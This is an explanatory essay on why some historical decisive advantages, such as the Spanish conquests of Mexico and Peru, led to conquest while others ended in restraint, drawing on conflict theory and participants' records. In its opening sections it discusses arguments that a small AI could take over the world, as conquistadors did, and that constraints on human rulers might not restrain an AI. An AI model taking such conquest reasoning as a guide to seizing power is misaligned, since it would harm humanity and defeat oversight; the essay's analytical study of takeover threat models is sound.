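# Why some decisive advantages in history led to conquest and others did not

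## What it means to hold a decisive advantage and to use it

A large advantage in weapons, wealth or organisation has sometimes let a small group take over a far larger society. At other times the stronger side has stopped at trade, tribute or a fixed border. Brown University's *The Spanish Conquest* recounts how, on 16 November 1532, 168 Spaniards under Francisco Pizarro ambushed the Inca king Atahualpa at Cajamarca in Peru, seized him and massacred his guards. This was an early step in the conquest of the largest kingdom in the Americas. Augustus, the first Roman emperor, ruled most of the lands around the Mediterranean, but according to Cassius Dio (*Roman History*, 56.33), he advised his successor to be satisfied with the empire as it stood, since a larger one would be hard to guard and Rome might lose what it already had.

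People who study the risks of advanced AI are interested in such cases. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) used two Spanish conquests and one Portuguese one to argue that a small force with a modest edge can quickly conquer large parts of the world, and that takeover by a small AI is therefore less implausible than people sometimes think. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the newsletter writer pimpale argues that much AI policy thinking rests on the assumption that an actor with a sufficiently more advanced AI could disempower all its opponents. Testing that assumption against history requires counting the cases where the stronger side failed or never tried, as well as the famous conquests.

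### Terms

A decisive advantage is a superiority great enough that its holder could subdue its rivals if it chose to and could bear the losses and expense. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a much greater superiority, enough to achieve complete world domination. Pizarro may have had a decisive advantage over the Incas in 1532, but nobody at the time had one in Bostrom's sense.

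What counts as holding or using a decisive advantage depends on the circumstances. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also require much more than the power to destroy, because a world ruler might have to be safe from every present and future attack. Advantages also depend on the purpose they serve. The political scientist Baldwin argued in *Power Analysis and World Politics* that nobody can say how powerful an actor is without specifying who is trying to get whom to do what. Bombers with nuclear weapons may deter a nuclear attack but be no help in rescuing a captured ship at short notice. Unlike money, most means of political power don't convert easily from one use to another. An army that can win a battle, for example, may be unable to collect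 taxes from the people it has beaten.

To exploit a decisive advantage is to turn it into lasting rule over others, which takes more than a victory or a favourable bargain. Restraint means stopping short of rule that the holder could probably have imposed, whether or not the reason is moral. A ruler who spares a neighbour out of scruple shows restraint in this sense, as does one who thinks the neighbour's land is worthless.

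### Four questions about any advantage

"The stronger side did not conquer" can describe several different histories. To tell them apart, it helps to ask in turn whether the stronger side could have won, whether it tried, whether it could hold what it won, and whether it benefited from holding it.

Hernando de Soto's expedition to North America had a clear edge in open battle but not a decisive advantage over the region it meant to conquer. De Soto, a veteran of Peru, landed in Florida in 1539 with 600 men and 300 horses, intending to conquer and settle the Gulf region. At Mabila, a fortified village in what is now Alabama, his army killed between 2,500 and 5,000 people and lost 40 of its own, according to the National Park Service's *Hernando de Soto*. The expedition still failed. Night attacks wore the army down, it found no gold, and de Soto died of a fever west of the Mississippi.

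Other holders of a decisive advantage never attempted conquest. When a disputed succession weakened Parthia, Rome's rival to the east, Augustus settled with it by diplomacy. According to Strgacich's *Roman Restraint* (2025), he recovered the legionary standards that Parthia had captured from earlier Roman armies, and in return he presumably promised not to put a rival claimant on the Parthian throne by force. He may not have been able to conquer Parthia, where one Roman army had met disaster in 53 BC and a second had narrowly escaped it, and he may have rightly judged that an invasion was too risky. A more recent example is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons after 1945. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* discusses it alongside Bostrom's view that many of the things that keep people from exploiting such a position would not restrain an artificial system.

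Rome's experience in Germany belongs under the third question. Its armies campaigned for years beyond the Rhine, then lost three legions, about 20,000 men, in the Teutoburg Forest in AD 9, and the country never truly came under Roman rule. The emperor Tiberius later gave up on keeping a presence east of the river and worked to set the German leaders against one another.

Scholars disagree about whether conquest pays. J. C. Sharman, quoted in the Asian Review of Books' review of his 2019 book *Empires of the Weak*, calls nineteenth-century empires "often essentially prestige projects" that added little to the military or economic power of the countries that built them. Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, studied the German occupations of the two world wars, the Japanese empire and Soviet dealings with Eastern Europe, among other cases, and concluded that a ruthless invader can profit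 from an industrial society by repressing opposition and compelling collaboration. The two findings need not conflict, because Liberman's conquerors took over factories that were already running, and most nineteenth-century colonies had few factories.

The first three questions fit together as a chain of probabilities. Write "edge" for any superiority at all, decisive or not:

P(lasting rule | edge) = P(attempt | edge) × P(victory | edge, attempt) × P(holding | edge, attempt, victory)

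If half of all holders of a decisive advantage attacked, half of the attackers won, and half of the winners kept what they took, only one advantage in eight would lead to lasting rule, even though no single step looks unlikely. Profit affects this result indirectly, because a ruler who expects conquest to be unprofitable has less reason to attack and less reason to stay. Those who attacked probably had better odds, or thought they did, so their success rate probably overstates how well holders who never attacked would have done.

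A decisive advantage can be exploited partly or fully. Afonso de Albuquerque, the Portuguese commander in Kokotajlo's third case, wanted to seize and hold the strategic ports of the Indian Ocean so that nobody else could trade there, but he did not plan to conquer the empires behind them. Tribute takes part of a society's wealth and leaves its ruler in place. A treaty may let an outsider control another society's trade, finance or policy without administering its territory, an arrangement historians call informal empire. If these cases of partial exploitation count as conquests, advantages usually get used, whereas counting only annexed territory makes restraint look fairly common.

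### What might make the difference

Seven factors recur in explanations of why some advantages led to conquest. The first is local allies, people from the invaded region who fight for, finance, supply or inform the invader for their own reasons. *Myths of military revolution*, an article on European expansion, credits them with much of what Europeans achieved before the Industrial Revolution, and new weapons and tactics with very little. Another is disease, at least in the Americas, where smallpox and other infections from Europe killed vast numbers of people, though how much this contributed to conquest is disputed. Kokotajlo first cautioned that his lesson might hold only in times of chaos and disruption, but withdrew the caveat after reading three long histories. He also notes that plague played no part in Albuquerque's success.

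Fragmentation, the division of a region or its elite into groups that do not act together against an outsider, is closely tied to how many allies a conqueror can find. The Incas were fighting a civil war when Pizarro arrived. *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 6* (McAllister, Lawrence and colleagues, 2015) discusses Paul MacDonald's book *Networks of Domination*, which argues that conquest is easiest where local elites have close ties to the conqueror and few to one another. Adria Lawrence, one of the reviewers, was not sure that fragmentation always helps the conqueror. Many small and powerless groups may be easy to subdue, but several strong ones may each require a separate, expensive war. A united elite can also surrender together, as France's did in 1940.

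The remaining factors mostly concern the conqueror. Motives differ from one political system to another. In the Roman Republic, military glory was the most valued credential for office, and generals increasingly made war for its own sake and for profit. Augustus had no rivals left to impress, and Strgacich, following the Roman biographer Suetonius, suggests that this freed him to fight for stable frontiers. Governing cost is the yearly cost of holding and administering a territory after conquering it, and Cassius Dio has Augustus advise against expansion on these grounds. A government's control over its own agents matters because those at the frontier may want a war that the government does not. Hernán Cortés invaded Mexico illegally, and when the Spanish governor sent a larger force to arrest him, he defeated it and took the survivors into his own army.

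Finally, a ruler may hold back out of fear of other powers, either because a third state could attack while the army is away or because the target is itself too strong to provoke. *Myths of military revolution* emphasizes European deference to powerful Asian and African states. But fear can also lead a ruler to seize a territory before a competitor does, as European governments did in the nineteenth-century scramble for Africa.

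### Why a list of conquests cannot settle the matter

Kokotajlo anticipated the charge that he had cherry-picked his cases. He replied that three such conquerors from one small region and period could hardly be a coincidence, and that the conquistadors had not made many failed attempts for only a few successes. He also reported a small test in which, having started with Cortés and Pizarro, he predicted that a similar story would turn up elsewhere at about the same time, looked for one, and found Albuquerque. But because he was looking for a success, his search could not turn up a failed conquest.

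Spain's early expeditions to Florida and the Georgia coast failed. Juan Ponce de León sailed to Florida in 1521 in search of riches, and Calusa warriors killed him. Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón founded a settlement on the Georgia coast in 1526, but according to a Macmillan history textbook it soon collapsed amid sickness. Pánfilo de Narváez followed in 1528 and de Soto in 1539. Expeditions to Florida often had hundreds of soldiers with guns, horses and armour, and *The Western Invasion* attributes their failure to the resistance of peoples such as the Timucua, Calusa and Apalachee. USF Libraries' *Early Stages of Conquest and Exploration, 1513-1565* explains how they resisted. Archers avoided open ground, attacked while the Spaniards were busy with chores or crossing bad terrain, and could shoot three or four arrows in the time a soldier took to reload a crossbow or an arquebus, an early long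 gun. Their cane arrows splintered on impact, and the splinters went through the weak parts of the armour.

De Soto's expedition does not fit easily with Kokotajlo's account. Kokotajlo thinks the conquistadors' advantage came partly from experience, with Pizarro learning from Cortés. De Soto had served under Pizarro, brought more than three times as many men as Pizarro had at Cajamarca, and used the same tactic of taking rulers hostage. Yet his expedition did not lead to conquest, and he is remembered in American history, according to American Heritage, as the first white man to see the Mississippi.

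If Mexico and Peru are added to these four expeditions, two of the six succeeded, and six is nowhere near a full count. Kokotajlo could reply that the Aztec and Inca empires were, as he points out, the two largest in the Americas, so the Spanish won both times they attacked a great empire. Disputes about selection often turn on the frame of comparison, and *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in case studies, finds that they get bogged down in disagreement over which frame is right. The frame matters here because, if the Spanish record is good only against empires with a capital and a single ruler to capture, it is evidence about that kind of target and much weaker evidence about what a small force with an edge can do in general.

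The general error is to confuse the chance that a conqueror had an advantage with the chance that someone with an advantage conquers. Suppose that 100 expeditions set out with better weapons than their opponents and 10 of them conquered something. Anyone who studies only the conquerors will find that all 10 had better weapons, but the chance that an expedition with better weapons succeeded was 1 in 10. The list of conquerors would be the same if 12 or 1,000 expeditions had set out, so you can't tell from the list how likely success was.

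Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, showed how far choosing cases by their outcome can mislead competent scholars. Researchers trying to explain rapid economic growth had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, found that all five governments tightly controlled organised labour, and concluded that such control helps growth. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with growth in income per head between 1960 and 1982. Repression accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in growth among East Asian countries, but only 7 per cent across the developing world, where more repression went with slightly slower growth. The East Asian sample was misleading because the whole region was growing unusually fast, so choosing by region came close to choosing by outcome. Studying Iberian adventurers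 of the early sixteenth century carries the same risk. Geddes added that her simple test did not disprove the labour theory, and de Soto's failure likewise does not prove that weapons or cunning made no difference in Peru.

A related distortion affects even data sets that include every existing country. Waldner and Smith point out in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics* that such data sets omit countries that did not survive, and that the factor under study may have helped to eliminate them. Conquest is an obvious way for a state to disappear from the data.

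### Advantages inferred from victories

If the only evidence that the Spanish had a decisive advantage is that they won, then it is circular to say that they won because of it. An explanation needs a measure of the advantage that an observer could in principle have taken beforehand, such as soldiers, ships, cannon, money or sworn allies. Baldwin reports this requirement as one attraction of treating power as a kind of cause, since a cause must be separate from its effect.

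The problem is worst for less tangible advantages. Kokotajlo judges that Spanish technology was good but not overwhelming, and offers strategic and diplomatic cunning as his "non-expert guess about the missing factor". He may be right, but he infers cunning because something must have made up the difference. So far the only evidence for it is the victory itself, and confirming it would take some independent sign. Political will raises the same difficulty. McAllister and colleagues relate MacDonald's point that will is partly a product of success, because easy victories create enthusiasm and hard campaigns drain it. Military superiority has the opposite problem as an explanation of colonial conquest. On the usual view, European armies had it almost everywhere they went, so it cannot explain why some conquests were easy and others ruinous.

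A historian may credit a strong state with restraint for leaving its neighbour alone when it could not have won a war. Calling this restraint requires separate evidence that the state could have conquered its neighbour, such as earlier victories over similar opponents or estimates of its chances made at the time.

No single kind of evidence covers all four questions. Formal models of conflict can show when a stronger side would do better to bargain than to fight, given stated assumptions about costs and trust. Letters and memoirs from Mexico and Peru can show what the invaders intended and who fought beside them, though many of the writers were seeking rewards. Bones, traces of pathogens and population counts can help to separate deaths in battle from deaths in epidemics. The East India Company's papers and treaties can show step by step how a trading firm became a government in Bengal. Comparing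 a society that fell with a similar one that held out can suggest which difference between them mattered. Statistics on many countries can include the failures and non-events that famous cases leave out. Official archives can show whether a government ordered a conquest or learned of it afterwards, and imperial accounts can show whether rule was profitable, and for whom. Rulers' own statements can supply their reasons for stopping, though some of these may be excuses. Experimenters can give one player an advantage and hold everything else fixed, which historians cannot do, but the stakes are much smaller.

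## What theories of conflict predict about when the strong conquer

Formal theories of conflict treat conquest as a choice. A ruler weighs what a territory would bring in against what it would take to win and hold it, then compares the net gain with what a bargain would bring. The political scientists Robert Gilpin and James Fearon and the economists Kenneth Boulding and Jack Hirshleifer worked out different parts of this calculation.

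### Expansion until it stops paying

Gilpin (1981), in *War and Change in World Politics*, argued that a state expands until the marginal cost of going further equals or exceeds the marginal benefit, so even a rich state with a victorious army can have a sound reason to stop. The marginal cost is the cost of adding one more province, which can differ greatly from the average cost per province. Suppose that every province yields 10 a year, and that holding the first costs 1 a year, the second 2, the third 4, the fourth 8 and the fifth 16. A ruler who follows Gilpin's rule takes four provinces and stops, even if the army could easily take a fifth. Five provinces would still produce a surplus of 19 a year, but four produce 25.

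Early conquests often make later ones easier, because new revenue pays for more soldiers and large states benefit from economies of scale. Expansion later becomes harder as the army reaches deserts, forests or unfamiliar diseases, neighbours ally against the growing state, and people in distant provinces begin to think they would do better alone. Gilpin cites the historian Mark Elvin, who suggested in a study of China that an empire's costs tend to grow geometrically with its size while its resources grow only arithmetically.

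Weapons matter on this account because they change the resources needed for conquest. Gilpin counts the offence as superior when the resources needed to take a territory are worth less than the territory itself, so a barren province may be safe even if it is poorly defended. He also thought that many military advantages are short-lived. Enemies can soon copy a simple weapon, but they may be unable to copy the discipline or social organisation behind an army like Rome's. The nomads of the steppe periodically overran settled empires but seldom kept them for long, because they could not manage the economies they had captured.

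Gilpin expected the form of expansion to change with the economy. When wealth came from farming, more land meant more to tax. Industrial powers such as Britain and the United States could gain more by organising world trade than by taking land. The scramble for Africa does not fit this well, since industrial states were then annexing land rapidly. Gilpin's rule that states expand until the costs catch up with the benefits is also hard to refute, because wherever a state stops, one can say it had reached that point. Gilpin offered his ideas as a plausible explanation and did not claim to have tested them. A test needs figures for the costs, which have to come from imperial accounts.

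### Strength and distance

Boulding gave distance as one reason why costs rise. His "loss-of-strength gradient" is the rate at which a state's military and political power falls with each unit of distance from its home base. *Risk Distance* (Demarest, Welch and Bartles, 2016) describes his simplest diagram, which puts two countries at points on a line and draws each one's strength as a slope running down from home.

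Suppose that country A has a strength of 100 at home and country B, 1,000 kilometres away, has 40. Each loses 10 points of strength for every 100 kilometres from home. The two are equally strong 800 kilometres from A, where each has a strength of 20. A is stronger across most of the distance between them, but its strength falls to zero by the time it reaches B's capital. If better ships halve the loss for both, A arrives at B's capital with 50 against 40 and can take it, even though neither army has grown.

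Gilpin used the gradient to explain why most great empires before the railway grew up around water. He argued that good horses let the Arabs and Mongols, two apparent exceptions, cross desert and steppe much as others crossed the sea. He accepted that geography, disease and morale also affect how quickly strength falls with distance. Local allies fight close to home, so an outsider who recruits them avoids much of this loss without any improvement in transport. Yet the debate over whether equal or unequal power is more likely to lead to conflict has generally overlooked the gradient, according to *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025).

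### Decisiveness and the paradox of power

A stronger side can also lose its edge because the weaker side tries harder. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, examined formulas that turn effort into success. In the best known, which he took from the economist Gordon Tullock, the odds of winning depend on the ratio of the two sides' efforts:

p1/p2 = (F1/F2)^m

Here p1 and p2 are the two sides' chances of winning, or their shares of the prize, and F1 and F2 are the resources they put into fighting. The exponent m measures how decisive conflict is. A side that puts in twice as much as its opponent has odds of about 1.4 to 1 if m is 0.5, 2 to 1 if m is 1, and 8 to 1 if m is 3. As m goes to infinity, the side that puts in more becomes certain to win.

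Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, argued that poorer contenders often gain ground on richer ones because they have reason to put a larger fraction of their resources into fighting. In his model, whose equations Heley (2022) restates in *The Paradox of Power*, each side divides its resources between production and fighting. Everything the two sides produce goes into a common pool, and the contest formula determines how they share it.

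Suppose a rich side has 200 units, a poor side has 100, and the pool is the sum of what they produce. If m is 1, each side does best to put 75 units into fighting, which is three quarters of the poor side's units and three eighths of the rich side's. Both sides commit the same amount because moving a unit from production to fighting shrinks the pool equally, whichever side moves it. The remaining 150 units go into the pool and each side gets 75, even though the rich side started with twice as much.

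Raising m makes a small lead in effort worth more, so both sides put more into fighting until the poor side has nothing left to commit. With m at 5, the poor side puts in all 100 of its units, the rich side puts in about 119, and the rich side takes roughly 71 per cent of a much smaller pool. Its advantage, which started at 2 to 1, has grown to about 2.4 to 1. In this example the paradox ends when m reaches about 4.3. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith later tested the model's predictions in a laboratory.

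Poverty can end the paradox even when m is low. The lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* analyse a contest between two nations for an outside prize, with m equal to 1. The nations do equally well despite unequal wealth if the poorer one controls resources worth at least a quarter of the prize. If it has only 4 per cent, it spends everything and gains 16 per cent of the prize's value after costs, while its rival gains 64 per cent. The notes also show that when both sides have enough resources for the effort they want, a side that fights twice as effectively per unit of effort nets four times as much as the other. In this model, better weapons or tactics are a more dependable advantage than wealth because the opponent does not cancel them out by trying harder.

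A would-be conqueror's chances depend heavily on what makes m high or low. If a society falls apart when an enemy seizes its king, a single success decides a great deal, and Pizarro's ambush at Cajamarca may have been such a success. De Soto's opponents, archers who avoided open ground and came back at night, made each Spanish victory count for less. But m, too, must be measured independently of who won.

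The ratio formula also has a flaw that Hirshleifer himself pointed out. A side that makes no effort loses everything, so giving up is never sensible. He proposed an alternative in which success depends on the difference between the two efforts. It suits wars with refuges, poor information and tired victors, who may struggle to find and extract all the spoils even when nobody resists. Under this formula, one side may submit if it values the prize much less than the other does. In his example, a contestant who values the prize at 100 gives up against one who values it at 400, and still keeps about 7 per cent. Since people usually care more about their own country than an invader does, the side that gives up may well be the invader.

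### Why settlement normally beats war

Hirshleifer's contestants cannot make a deal. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states that can make one would fail to, when war destroys things they could have shared. Suppose two states are dividing $100, and either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is then worth an average of $30 to each, so any division that gives each state more than $30 is better for both.

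If side A would win a war against side B with probability p, and war would cost them cA and cB as fractions of what is at stake, both would rather settle than fight as long as A's share is between p − cA and p + cB. This assumes that they can divide what is in dispute and that neither enjoys gambling. Higher costs widen the range of such settlements, and Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025) argue that conflict costs considerably more than the economic losses that economists have traditionally focused on.

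A decisive advantage changes how much each side gets, but it doesn't remove the reason to settle. If A's chance of winning the $100 rises to 95 per cent, war is worth $75 to A and minus $15 to B, so B would do better to hand over the entire sum than to fight. Fearon's argument therefore predicts that wars of conquest should be rare, though the weak may still surrender their independence by treaty.

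Fearon found two main reasons why rational states fight anyway. The first is private information. Russia refused to compromise with Japan before their war of 1904–05, largely because Russian leaders thought Japan too weak to dare attack. The Japanese knew more about their own army and had better intelligence about Russia's. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan might have ruined its war plan by explaining it. Societies meeting for the first time probably know even less about each other's strength.

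The other reason is the commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one party will be able to break it later. Suppose that A is growing stronger and B is declining. A would like to promise that it will not use its future strength to demand more, but no court or higher authority can hold it to the promise. B may attack now because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it has no fear of invasion. In Fearon's model, it does so when

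δp2 − p1 > cB(1 − δ)²

where p1 and p2 are A's chances of winning now and in all later periods, and δ is the weight that each side gives to the next period compared with the present one. Costs are in units of what the whole prize yields in one period. Let δ be 0.9 and cB be 1. If A's chance will rise from 0.3 to 0.8, the left side is 0.42 and the right side 0.01, so B attacks. If it will rise only to 0.33, the left side is slightly negative and A can buy B off.

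A state that expects rivals to copy its weapons is the declining party in Fearon's model, so it has a reason to use its advantage while it lasts. A state with a secure lead can take time to bargain, since it will be just as strong next year.

Two related problems can also prevent a settlement. First, territory may be a source of power, so a small concession can lead to larger demands. Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union in 1939, partly because the Finns did not trust Stalin to stop there. A ruler asked for a fort or a harbour has similar grounds for suspicion. Second, if the advantage of striking first is large enough, no promise of peace is credible. Fearon doubted that this often causes war by itself, but Pizarro's 168 men had better odds ambushing Atahualpa than waiting for his army to attack.

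### A worked example

The following figures are hypothetical. A state can conquer a territory with probability 0.95, at a cost of 100 whether it wins or loses. The territory would yield revenue of 100 a year, and governing it would cost 90 a year, which leaves 10. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, 10 a year for ever is worth 10/0.05 = 200 today. The value of attempting conquest is

0.95 × (10/0.05) − 100 = 90

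The state could instead spend 40 to gain informal control, perhaps through a treaty with the local ruler, and collect 20 a year. That is worth 20/0.05 − 40 = 360.

| Option | Chance of success | Initial cost | Yearly gain | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conquest | 0.95 | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Conquest, victory certain | 1 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Conquest, victory certain and free | 1 | 0 | 10 | 200 |
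| Conquest, governing cost cut to 40 | 0.95 | 100 | 60 | 1,040 |
| Informal control | 1 | 40 | 20 | 360 |

Conquest is profitable, but informal control is four times as profitable. Better weapons cannot change this, because even a free and certain victory is worth only 200, less than informal control. Conquest becomes the more profitable choice if the cost of governing falls below about 76 a year, and at 40 a year it is worth nearly three times as much as informal control.

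Once an attacker's military edge is decisive, lowering the cost of rule may therefore matter more than widening that edge. Extra military strength matters more for a weaker attacker, because with these figures conquest loses money whenever the chance of victory is below one half. Military strength and the cost of rule are also linked. An army that everyone fears may face fewer revolts, which makes governing cheaper, and local allies can help win a war and then collect the taxes.

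The value of informal control depends on the local ruler continuing to pay. If the ruler is likely to stop once the outsider's army leaves, the commitment problem returns and annexation looks better. The value of conquest likewise depends on keeping the territory. With a 5 per cent chance of losing it each year, the 200 would shrink to about 100, and conquest would no longer pay for itself.

### Glory, religion, divided interests and error

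All these calculations assume a single decision-maker who wants material gain and estimates the odds sensibly. A ruler who wants glory also values victory itself. If a triumph is worth another 300 to the ruler in the example, the value of conquest rises from 90 to 375, just above that of informal control. A duty to spread a religion could have the same effect. But anyone can make the theory fit an unprofitable war by assuming afterwards that the ruler valued glory enough, so the motive needs independent evidence, such as what the ruler said or paid for before the war.

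States also contain people with different interests. Leaders may enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear its costs, a possibility Fearon considers very important but leaves out of his model. For an officer who pockets a tenth of the territory's revenue and pays for neither the war nor the administration, conquest would be worth 190 and informal control only 40. He would want the war even though his government would do better without it.

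Finally, leaders make mistakes. In Fearon's view, leaders with the same information may disagree about who would win simply because war is so complicated. He knew of no clear case in which leaders lowered their own estimate of winning because an opponent refused to back down. *War Is in the Error Term* goes further, treating the outbreak of war as partly random, which limits how well any list of causes could predict it. Errors about government can be as serious as errors about battle. A ruler who expects governing to cost 40 a year and finds that it costs 90 has fought for a territory worth 1,200 and won one worth 200. If the war has destroyed the local government needed for informal control, the ruler may still stay, because leaving would give up the 10 a year that remains after governing costs.

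## Participants' records of the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru

Participants in the conquests of Mexico and Peru wrote a good deal about them, and nearly all wanted something from the Spanish Crown. Their records are still the best evidence of what the invaders intended, who fought beside them, and why.

### Who left records, and what they wanted

Hernán Cortés wrote to Charles V, king of Spain and Holy Roman emperor, during the war in Mexico. Townsend (2003), in *Burying the White Gods*, considers his letters the only documents that an eyewitness undoubtedly wrote at the time. Cortés's licence allowed him to explore the mainland and bring captives back to Cuba, but not to conquer or settle. McCaa (1995), in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*, reads the letters as legal briefs meant to excuse his disobedience and secure his reward.

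Bernal Díaz del Castillo, one of Cortés's soldiers, wrote a long memoir as an ageing landholder in Guatemala. He sent one copy to Spain in 1576 and kept revising another until he died in 1584. Many other veterans sent the Crown petitions that listed their services and asked for pensions, offices or land. Because they wanted to be rewarded for their own service and wounds, they had little reason to mention the native soldiers who fought beside them.

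Native accounts have their own slant. In the 1550s the friar Bernardino de Sahagún had his students interview old men who had lived through the war, and the interviews went into an encyclopaedia now called the Florentine Codex. Townsend follows the historian James Lockhart, who noticed that its book on the conquest reads like two documents, a fable full of omens followed by a sober record of the fighting. The old men had probably been young warriors, so they knew the battles but not what the ruler had discussed with his advisers. The story that the Mexicans took Cortés for a returning god comes from the fable, and Cortés never told it.

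Tlaxcalans painted the Lienzo de Tlaxcala, a cloth from the mid-sixteenth century, to remind the Crown that their state had allied with Cortés. It shows them fighting beside Spaniards in battle after battle, but leaves out the earlier weeks in which Tlaxcala tried to destroy the expedition.

Lords from Peru's Jauja valley, whose people historians usually call the Huanca, listed what they had given Francisco Pizarro and later commanders. They apparently read the figures from knotted cords. Two such lists are Cusichac, Canchaya and Enaupari's *Memoria de lo que Sulichaque, cacique principal que fue del repartimiento* and Guacrapaucar's *Memoria de los indios que yo Don Jerónimo Guacrapaucar di al marquez*. The lords hoped for compensation, so they had a motive to inflate the totals.

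### Mexico: from the landing to the expulsion

Cortés landed near modern Veracruz in April 1519 with about 500 soldiers. The Aztec empire was the strongest power in the region. Its ruling people, the Mexica, lived in the island city of Tenochtitlan, now Mexico City, and collected tribute from much of central Mexico. At Cempoala, near the coast, local leaders complained that the Mexica ruler Moctezuma had recently subdued them by force and took their sons for sacrifice. In *Second Letter of Hernando Cortés to Charles V*, Cortés counted their province as an ally and said it had fifty towns and 50,000 warriors. On 16 August he set out from Cempoala with 300 foot soldiers and 15 horsemen, leaving 150 men at the coast.

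The Cempoalans advised Cortés to go through Tlaxcala, which was independent and at war with the Mexica. The Tlaxcalans attacked him. He claimed to have faced more than 100,000 of them on one day and more than 149,000 on the next, with almost no losses. The second figure would be close to every grown man in the province, whose population he put at 500,000. He overheard some of his soldiers calling him a madman and proposing to go back to the sea without him.

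Cortés defeated Tlaxcala without destroying its army. He raided towns before dawn while the warriors were elsewhere, burned more than ten of them, and cut off the hands of about fifty men whom he took for spies. Eventually the Tlaxcalan commander, Xicotencatl, came to ask for peace. He said that his people, hemmed in by the Mexica, had gone without salt and cotton to stay free, and that they had tried everything against the Spaniards without success. Townsend thinks the raids were decisive because Tlaxcala could not protect its families and could not sustain a war against a second powerful enemy.

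Envoys from Moctezuma were in the Spanish camp during the war. They offered a yearly tribute of gold, slaves and cloth if Cortés would stay away, and told him not to trust the Tlaxcalans. The Tlaxcalans gave him the same warning about the Mexica. Cortés was delighted by their hostility to each other. He thanked each side privately and recalled the Gospel verse about kingdoms divided against themselves.

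Moctezuma let Cortés and his Tlaxcalan allies into Tenochtitlan in November 1519. Townsend argues that he did so because the Spaniards had been winning in open country, and the Mexica's subjects might revolt if the Mexica failed to win quickly near their own capital.

Cortés wrote that he seized Moctezuma within about a week and ruled through him for months. Townsend doubts this, drawing on the historian Francis Brooks, who pointed out that Cortés sent nobody news of the capture and that his letter describes Moctezuma as a prisoner at one moment and in command at the next. An early native account and a friar's figure of eighty days in captivity both suggest that the seizure happened the following April. Cortés also had a legal reason to move the date back. Charles could annex only lands that submitted willingly or that he won in a just war, so it helped to claim that Moctezuma had submitted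 before his people "rebelled". If Townsend is right, Cortés spent most of that winter as a guest, and seizing Moctezuma gave him only a few weeks of control, followed by a disaster.

That April the force sent to arrest Cortés landed under Pánfilo de Narváez, and Cortés went to the coast and took command of its men. While he was away, his deputy Pedro de Alvarado massacred Mexica nobles during a religious dance, and the city rose against the garrison. Cortés marched back to relieve the garrison and was trapped in the city with it.

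### What Spanish arms could do alone

By Bernal Díaz's count, Cortés now had more than 1,300 Spaniards, with cannon, crossbows, steel armour and almost a hundred horses. It was his largest Spanish force yet. The Mexica removed the bridges, threw stones from the rooftops and cut off the food. The Spaniards built three wooden shelters for advancing through the streets, but stones stopped them on the first morning. Mexica leaders told Cortés they had calculated that they would outlast him even if they lost 25,000 people for each Spaniard. Moctezuma died during the fighting. Cortés blamed a stone thrown by one of Moctezuma's subjects, while others blamed the Spaniards.

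On the night of 30 June 1520 the Spaniards tried to slip out along a causeway. Cortés reported in his letter that 150 Spaniards and more than 2,000 native allies died. Townsend puts the Spanish dead at between 400 and 600, and a lower figure suited the letter's purpose. The Spaniards also lost all their artillery. A few days later the survivors, hungry and mostly wounded, met a large army on open ground and fought their way through it. Cortés wrote that the battle ended when an important enemy leader fell.

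So Spanish arms were enough to get a battered force across open country, but not to hold a hostile city. This is not a clean test of Spanish arms alone, because a city built on canals was about the worst place in Mexico for cavalry, and more than 3,000 Tlaxcalans had joined one of the Spanish sorties. The Spaniards therefore lost even with some local help.

At about the same time, men sent by Francisco de Garay, the governor of Jamaica, landed farther up the coast at the river Pánuco with much the same weapons but no comparable army of allies. According to Cortés, the inhabitants killed seven horses and 17 or 18 of the men, and the rest swam back to their ships.

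Cortés retreated to Tlaxcala, fearing that the Tlaxcalans would see how weak he was and kill his men to recover their freedom. In the first town, the Tlaxcalans would accept only gold for food. Meanwhile the Mexica were trying to rally the other states against him. McCaa credits a Tlaxcalan lord, Maxixcatzin, with persuading his people to stay loyal. The lords told Cortés they wanted revenge for the sons and brothers who had died in his service, and for older injuries. Cortés's own men begged him to go to the coast. He refused, partly because he thought allies who saw him run would change sides.

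### The siege of 1521

Over the next months Cortés attacked towns between Tlaxcala and the sea. Seven ships brought men and supplies in mid-1520, and three more came early in 1521. In Tlaxcala his carpenters built thirteen brigantines, small warships for the lake around Tenochtitlan, and the Tlaxcalans promised to send on the timbers. His third letter, translated in *Letters of Cortes* (1908), describes how he divided his forces in May 1521.

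| Division | Horsemen | Crossbowmen and gunners | Other Spaniards | Native allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedro de Alvarado | 30 | 18 | 150 | over 25,000 |
| Cristóbal de Olid | 30 | 18 | 160 | over 20,000 |
| Gonzalo de Sandoval | 24 | 19 | 150 | over 30,000 |
| Brigantines | – | – | 300, some with crossbows or guns | – |

That makes about 900 Spaniards and at least 75,000 allies, or more than 80 for each Spaniard. The Spanish total agrees with a muster that Cortés held a few weeks earlier. The allied figures are rough, and they grew. In an extract from the same letter, published by the American Historical Association as *Cortes Tries to Take Tenochtitlan*, Cortés claims more than 150,000 warriors on one day. Even if he exaggerated the 75,000 tenfold, the allies outnumbered the Spaniards by about eight to one.

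Cortés took Tenochtitlan with fewer Spaniards than he had when he lost it. The most obvious difference was the growth in his native army. He also had brigantines, which gave him control of the lake, and his captains cut the aqueduct that supplied fresh water. Smallpox had killed many of the defenders, including Cuitlahuac, the ruler who had driven him out.

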